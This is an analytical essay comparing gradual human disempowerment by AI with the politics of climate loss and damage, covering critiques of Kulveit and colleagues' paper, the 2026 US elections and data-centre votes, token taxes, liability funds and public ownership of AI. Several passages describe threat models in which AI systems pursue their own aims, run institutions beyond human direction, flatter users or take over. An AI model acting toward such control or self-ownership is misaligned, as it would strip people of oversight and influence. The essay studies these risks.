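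The labour share also doesn't measure leverage directly. Nurses receive a small part of national income, yet a nurses' strike can force a government to negotiate. A fall in the labour share could also come too late to be a timely warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do every task. Several years of falling labour share, together with job losses in the industries that use AI most, would be much better evidence than one low reading.

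### Who would still have power?

People could lose their wages and still have income from owning AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of this argument, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their human owners. If AI systems were paid, governments could tax that income heavily. AI advisers could also invest people's money as skilfully as anyone else's.

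Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it, and that collecting money in someone's name doesn't give that person control over it. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little say over how the government spends it. Another commenter, answering on Kulveit's behalf, added that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, but everyone in an economy without wages would be like a pensioner, who may starve if they lose their pension.

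The critic also doubts that the people at the top would lose power unless their AI was misaligned. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. If honest AI warned them that they were about to lose control, they would have strong reason to prevent it and would be few enough to reach a deal. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as a few people seizing most of the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

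In reply, Kulveit argued that leaders often serve their institutions more than they command them. Officials might end up merely approving the decisions of a government AI that was loyal to the state, while an AI loyal to the president would bring the country close to a dictatorship, which many people would resist. Kulveit pointed to British monarchs, who kept their titles while losing their power. But as another commenter noted, that took violence, including the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, so it is a poor example of rulers losing power without anyone noticing.

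Another of the paper's authors suggested that some leaders might knowingly give up control in exchange for a century of wealth and power before their AI takes over. The critic then tried to make the strongest case for the hypothesis and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, people come to believe AI deserves to replace them, and they choose AI products that flatter them over ones that tell them the truth.

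Even if the critic is right, most people could lose their influence. The critic accepts that wages could disappear and that states could lose much of their reason to serve ordinary citizens, leaving power with a small group of owners and officials. People without shares or political connections might not care much whether that power was held by humans or machines.

The critic's best practical point is that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond. That is reassuring as long as they respond while they still have votes and jobs, before governments and employers can easily do without them.

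### Can people lose power and still gain?

Some critics of the hypothesis compare humans to aristocrats in the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as factories created new fortunes, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people eventually lived much better. If AI makes the economy grow enough, humans could own a shrinking share of it and still be richer than they are today. They could live off their property, as retired people do. The law might also protect them, as it protects a weak person from millions of stronger ones.

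Duvenaud uses the same example but thinks English aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer, though he says he is no expert in history. Average wealth may matter less than whether people can afford what they need. Suppose someone's income rises from 50 to 150, while the cost of the land that feeds and houses them rises from 10 to 200 because AI firms want it for power plants. They could buy far more films and medicines but could no longer afford to live on that land.

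Duvenaud expects this stage to come late. For a long time, AI could make almost everything cheaper, and most people might be very comfortable. Trouble would begin once the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or energy became scarce. Others might then see a family with an acre of land as selfish, because the same resources could support millions of digital minds. He accepts that humans might always keep enough property to live on, and says he has no decisive argument that they won't.

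He told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. This is one researcher's estimate, and it covers faster takeovers by AI as well as gradual disempowerment. The future he considers most likely begins with gradual disempowerment but ends in a failure of alignment or a sudden takeover. He also counts as doom a world where strange but interesting beings have replaced humanity. He says his figure would be only 5–10% if he thought such a world was good.

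## Where the climate comparison holds for AI and where it fails

How people without power would fare depends on who, if anyone, ends up controlling the AI. There are three broad possibilities:

- *A few humans control it.* A government or a handful of owners commands AI systems that do as they are told, and needs hardly anyone else.
- *AI systems serve many owners.* Millions of people have a stake in obedient AI. The dangers are that competition pushes firms to ignore human interests, and that some people own nothing.
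- *No human controls it.* AI systems pursue aims of their own, or run firms and agencies that people can no longer direct.

These overlap with the three causes of risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025): people misusing AI, AI changing the economy and politics in ways nobody intended, and AI pursuing the wrong goals. The match is loose, since the paper puts the concentration of power in the second category.

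The table rates the outlook for people without power in each situation against that of today's climate victims. No study has made this comparison, so the ratings are inferences from the climate record and the arguments about AI.

| | A few humans in control | Many owners | No human in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Better | Better | Better |
| Decision-makers' concern for people | Similar | Better | Unknown, possibly much worse |
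| Cost of sparing people | Better | Better | Better until land or energy runs short |
| Chance of reversing the harm | Worse | Similar | Worse |
| Ease of tracing the harm | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Allies | Worse | Similar | Worse |

### Voters in the 2026 US elections

The starting position describes the present, so it is the same in every column. Most adults in rich democracies can vote, many own a home or a pension, and humans hold all the public offices. Small island states, by contrast, began with a seat in the climate talks but little bargaining power, and unborn people had neither.

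The American elections of November 2026 suggest that voters still have some influence over AI, whereas people in Tuvalu can't remove a foreign politician who approves a coal mine. People in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. They approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, residents voted to recall the mayor and two commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

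These voters also had a more useful veto than poor nations have in the climate talks. A town that refuses a data centre stops it from being built there, whereas emissions continue when the talks fail. The company can try another town, so one refusal achieves little, but many could matter. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of the planned American capacity. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that technology shares fell after the election on fears of slower building.

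Politicians had responded before the vote. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told the state's environmental regulator in September to stop issuing data centre permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns on this issue and wants Democrats to keep pursuing it, but the way it counted is unlikely to explain a change that large.

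The AI industry's money achieved less than its opponents feared. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors, started with more than $100 million, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that it had received no new donations in the latest quarter. It then lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by such groups lost. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favourable to AI. But Republicans lost all over the country, and such records may have been just as common among those who kept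 their seats.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% put AI first. The difference is probably mostly due to the questions, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still vote mainly on prices. Hashim concluded that AI did not decide votes outside some local contests. The Loss and Damage Fund is also a low priority for voters, but voters in Ohio live near the data centres and pay the electricity bills, so politicians have more reason to listen to them.

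The elections are much weaker evidence about what happens after people lose their leverage, because nearly everyone who voted lives in an economy that still depends on human work and taxes. The same was true of the people in the voting studies. The main complaints were about bills, water and the environment, although one of Buchanan's focus groups also disliked data centres because "nobody actually works" there. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted that politicians don't yet have a good answer to job losses.

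People in countries without a large AI company also had no vote in these elections, and their starting position is closer to that of small island states.

### Would the decision-makers care?

Directors of coal companies breathe the same air as everyone else, have grandchildren and can feel sorry for people in a flooded village. Sympathy has brought climate victims some help, such as Denmark's early pledge, though very little compared with what they have lost.

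If a few humans controlled the AI, their motives would probably be much like those of today's emitters. Some would be generous, but they could protect their own water and farmland while letting other people's deteriorate, and they might rarely meet anyone who suffered as a result. It would be better if many people owned the AI. In Hauser's game, a majority that cared a little about later players could save the pool, provided its decision bound everyone, and a broad group of owners could protect other people in the same way.

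The AI-run firms in Critch's story don't need clean air or food, so their self-interest doesn't protect the people who do. In this respect the outlook is worse than for climate victims, because the people harming them need those things too. But developers have some influence over what an AI system values, and nobody had similar influence over the directors of oil companies. An AI system that reliably cared about people might treat Bangladeshis better than German voters do. We can't judge from the climate record how likely that is, because every decision-maker in it was human.

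### The cost of sparing people

Supporting 8 billion people at $5,000 a year each would cost $40 trillion, about a third of what the world produces now. In an economy a hundred times larger, the same support would cost about a third of one percent of output. This supports Christiano's argument that owners of AI could keep everyone else alive without noticing the expense.

Climate victims have often gone unpaid even when paying them would have been cheap. Pledges to the Loss and Damage Fund total about 0.0007% of one year's world output, while the lower estimate of developing countries' annual climate losses is about 0.4%. A low cost makes help more likely only if the ruler already wants to give it.

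The cost would also be highest when a country could least afford it. If a country lost a quarter of its jobs before AI had made it much richer, it would have to support the displaced workers out of roughly today's income, while its companies faced the strongest pressure to cut costs. Much later, the cost could rise again if AI firms bid up the price of land and energy. Owners who wanted people to survive could reserve some land for them, but if no human were in control, that would depend on the AI's goals.

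### Speed, reversal and proof

Governments took 31 years after Vanuatu proposed an insurance pool to agree to create a loss and damage fund. There may be far less time to act on AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as summer 2027. Gradual disempowerment could take decades longer, but a process as slow as the loss and damage talks might still finish after most people had lost the power to influence it.

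Faster harm does give its victims an advantage, because a minister who ignores mass layoffs may have to face them at the next election, unlike one who neglects the climate. By late November 2026, California had proposed emergency shutdowns of AI systems and independent monitors in AI companies' laboratories.

Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophes, which affect around a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, from existential disasters, which leave people no chance to recover or learn from the mistake. Climate change is partly irreversible, since a drowned island won't come back within anyone's lifetime, but the survivors can still build sea walls and elect better governments. Losing power is harder to undo, because people need some power to win it back. If a few rulers had automated police, reversal would depend on them changing their minds. If there were many owners instead, people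 could still persuade a majority to change the rules.

Proving who caused a harm will often be harder for AI than for climate change. Countries report their emissions, and researchers can trace the effects from one country to another. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the law has not settled what the developer owes. The cause of job losses is even harder to prove, because an employer can blame a recession or foreign competition, and Mamo doubts that regulators could easily tell when automation was responsible.

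Tracing harm would be easier if a few people controlled everything, since everyone would know whom to blame. But that would do little for the people harmed unless there were a court that those in control had to obey.

### Judges, scientists and other allies

AOSIS relied on London lawyers, UN scientists and the European Union, and later on the International Court of Justice. These allies had power or authority that didn't depend on the strength of the islands. In an economy run by AI, the people who might help the weak could be losing influence at the same time.

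Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems might draft legislation, interpret it and eventually decide cases, until people could not deal with the law without AI help. A government might also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grew. Companies could spend their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

AI could also help the weaker side. An AI lawyer could read every draft of a climate decision overnight for a small delegation. A Peruvian farmer with good AI advice might not need ten years and a campaign group to sue a German power company. But the power company would have AI lawyers too, probably better ones, and an AI adviser may be unreliable in a dispute with the company that owns it.

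If ownership were widely spread, people without shares could seek allies among the owners, much as poor nations seek allies among rich ones. If a few humans ruled, everyone else would have to find allies within that small group. If no human were in control, the only useful allies would be AI systems.

### Agreeing the terms beforehand

Vanuatu asked for compulsory contributions before most of the damage had happened. Developing countries eventually got a voluntary fund without liability, which by October 2026 had reserved only about 0.4% of what Nepal needed. This suggests that people who may lose out to AI should establish their claims early and make the payments automatic. The inference rests on one long negotiation, and nobody tried Vanuatu's plan, which might have failed for other reasons. But the inference fits bargaining theory, in which a poor victim is protected only by holding the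 right from the start.

Someone must still enforce the claim after most people have lost their leverage. Three current proposals for AI deal with this problem differently.

### Token taxes

AI models process text in short pieces called tokens, and companies often charge customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose researching a tax on these sales. They say governments should pass such taxes "before governments lose all incentives to do so", which is close to the lesson from climate politics.

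Governments may need the money. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Anton Korinek and another economist, Lockwood, for the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing work:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxes shrink the amount of taxable work. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, but only 9% when capital gets 90%.

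Cloud companies, whose computers run the models, would help to collect the tax:

1. The cloud company checks the number of tokens that the AI company reports.
2. If it can't verify the number, the AI company pays a standard amount for that type of model.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect the model's inner workings.

Researchers cannot yet do the first two reliably, so the tax would depend on inspections that companies will resist. A business that ran an open model on its own computers could also avoid the tax unless governments tracked advanced chips.

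Poor countries could collect the tax themselves, from sales to their own people, whereas the Loss and Damage Fund depends on donors. If 170 million Bangladeshis each spent $20 a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $340 million, more than the $250 million that the Fund's board first budgeted for its start-up phase. But the US threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and similar tariffs could hurt Bangladesh more, because it depends far more than the EU on clothing exports. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in regional groups, which would help, as it has helped island states.

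The tax applies only to sales to final customers, which leaves two gaps that matter for disempowerment. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI might owe nothing, and the tax would raise little if AI firms traded mainly with each other. Irwin and colleagues confine the proposal to an economy where humans are still the main consumers. They also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits reach "transformative levels", when companies would be better able to fight it. A law passed now with an automatic trigger, like the one in Vanuatu's pool, would be safer.

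Any government would want to keep collecting this tax, so the main doubt is whether it would spend the money on its people. A state that lives on token taxes resembles a rentier state. Irwin and colleagues exaggerate that danger by wrongly claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Kulveit and colleagues argue more carefully that a state that hands out the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over its citizens. Token taxes could work well while votes still decide how governments spend money. If a few rulers held power, they could keep the revenue, and if no human were in control, there might be no government able to collect it.

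### Liability and compensation funds

Tran looks at how law and insurance already deal with harm that crosses borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people for vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove fault, even in countries with weak courts. Nuclear treaties make a reactor's operator liable for any accident, even if the operator was careful. They also arrange the money for compensation in advance. Under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from national cover and €300 million jointly from member governments.

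The shared layer grew out of the 1963 treaty that AOSIS copied for its pool, so industrialised countries had accepted much the same arrangement for nuclear accidents that they later refused for rising seas. Tran's history suggests that possible victims of nuclear accidents got protection partly because investors needed a deal. American companies were reluctant to build reactors when a single accident could ruin them, so in 1957 Congress limited the private insurance they had to buy and added a government guarantee. AI companies are already building without such a deal, which leaves possible victims with less to bargain with. Tran doesn't draw this conclusion and instead stresses US-China rivalry as an obstacle.

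Tran proposes no specific institution and sees problems with copying these. A reactor has one operator, but a harmful chatbot may have several companies behind it, including start-ups that can't afford to pay. A fund backed by taxpayers could let companies keep the profits while the public covers the losses. Slow harm is also difficult to compensate because claims have time limits. The Paris Convention generally gives people ten years to claim for damaged property, and many members have extended the limit to thirty years for injuries.

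Gradual disempowerment fits such a scheme badly because it involves no accident. A translator whose customers switch to AI loses a livelihood but usually has no right to sue over that kind of competition. A good fund could compensate people for dangerous medical advice or a failed power grid and still do nothing about most people losing their influence. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, similarly said at the Newsweek event Mills describes that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

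Courts would enforce the payments, and insurers could help prevent the harm. An insurer that has to pay for a company's accidents will want the company to be careful, whether or not the insurer cares about the victims. Future generations have never had an ally with that kind of self-interest. But insurers pay because a court can make them, so the arrangement fails if AI companies or their rulers can ignore judges. Money already in a fund would be safer than a promise to pay, though a government could seize it.

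Hashim thinks the new Congress could consider strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they were not careless. President Trump would still have to sign the bill.

### Shared ownership

People could also own part of the AI, directly or through a public fund. Irwin and colleagues mention AI sovereign wealth funds in passing, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning capital could keep people well off after wages disappear. Neither paper contains a detailed plan, so the rest of this assessment is inference.

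Of the three remedies, ownership fits the climate lesson best, because shareholders don't have to trace a harm, prove fault or wait for a donor. Their claim exists before any harm occurs, and its value grows with the AI economy.

A public stake in an AI company would be expensive to buy. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. At that price, a 10% stake would have cost $130 billion, or about $380 for every American. But a government might not have to pay in cash, because as long as voters can still block data centres, it could ask for shares in return for permission to build them. In climate politics, small island states never controlled anything that emitters needed as much as AI companies need that permission.

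Even people with votes can struggle to protect such a claim. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil income. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto a year later. Shares in people's own names would be harder for a politician to cut, but people who lost their jobs might sell theirs cheaply.

Widespread ownership would be partly self-enforcing, because millions of owners would have a reason to defend each other's property rights. But a few rulers with automated police could cancel people's shares, or keep paying dividends while ignoring shareholders' votes. If no human were in control, shares might be worthless, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems could in effect own themselves. A fund for Americans would also do nothing for Bangladeshis, who would have to ask American voters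 for part of the money.
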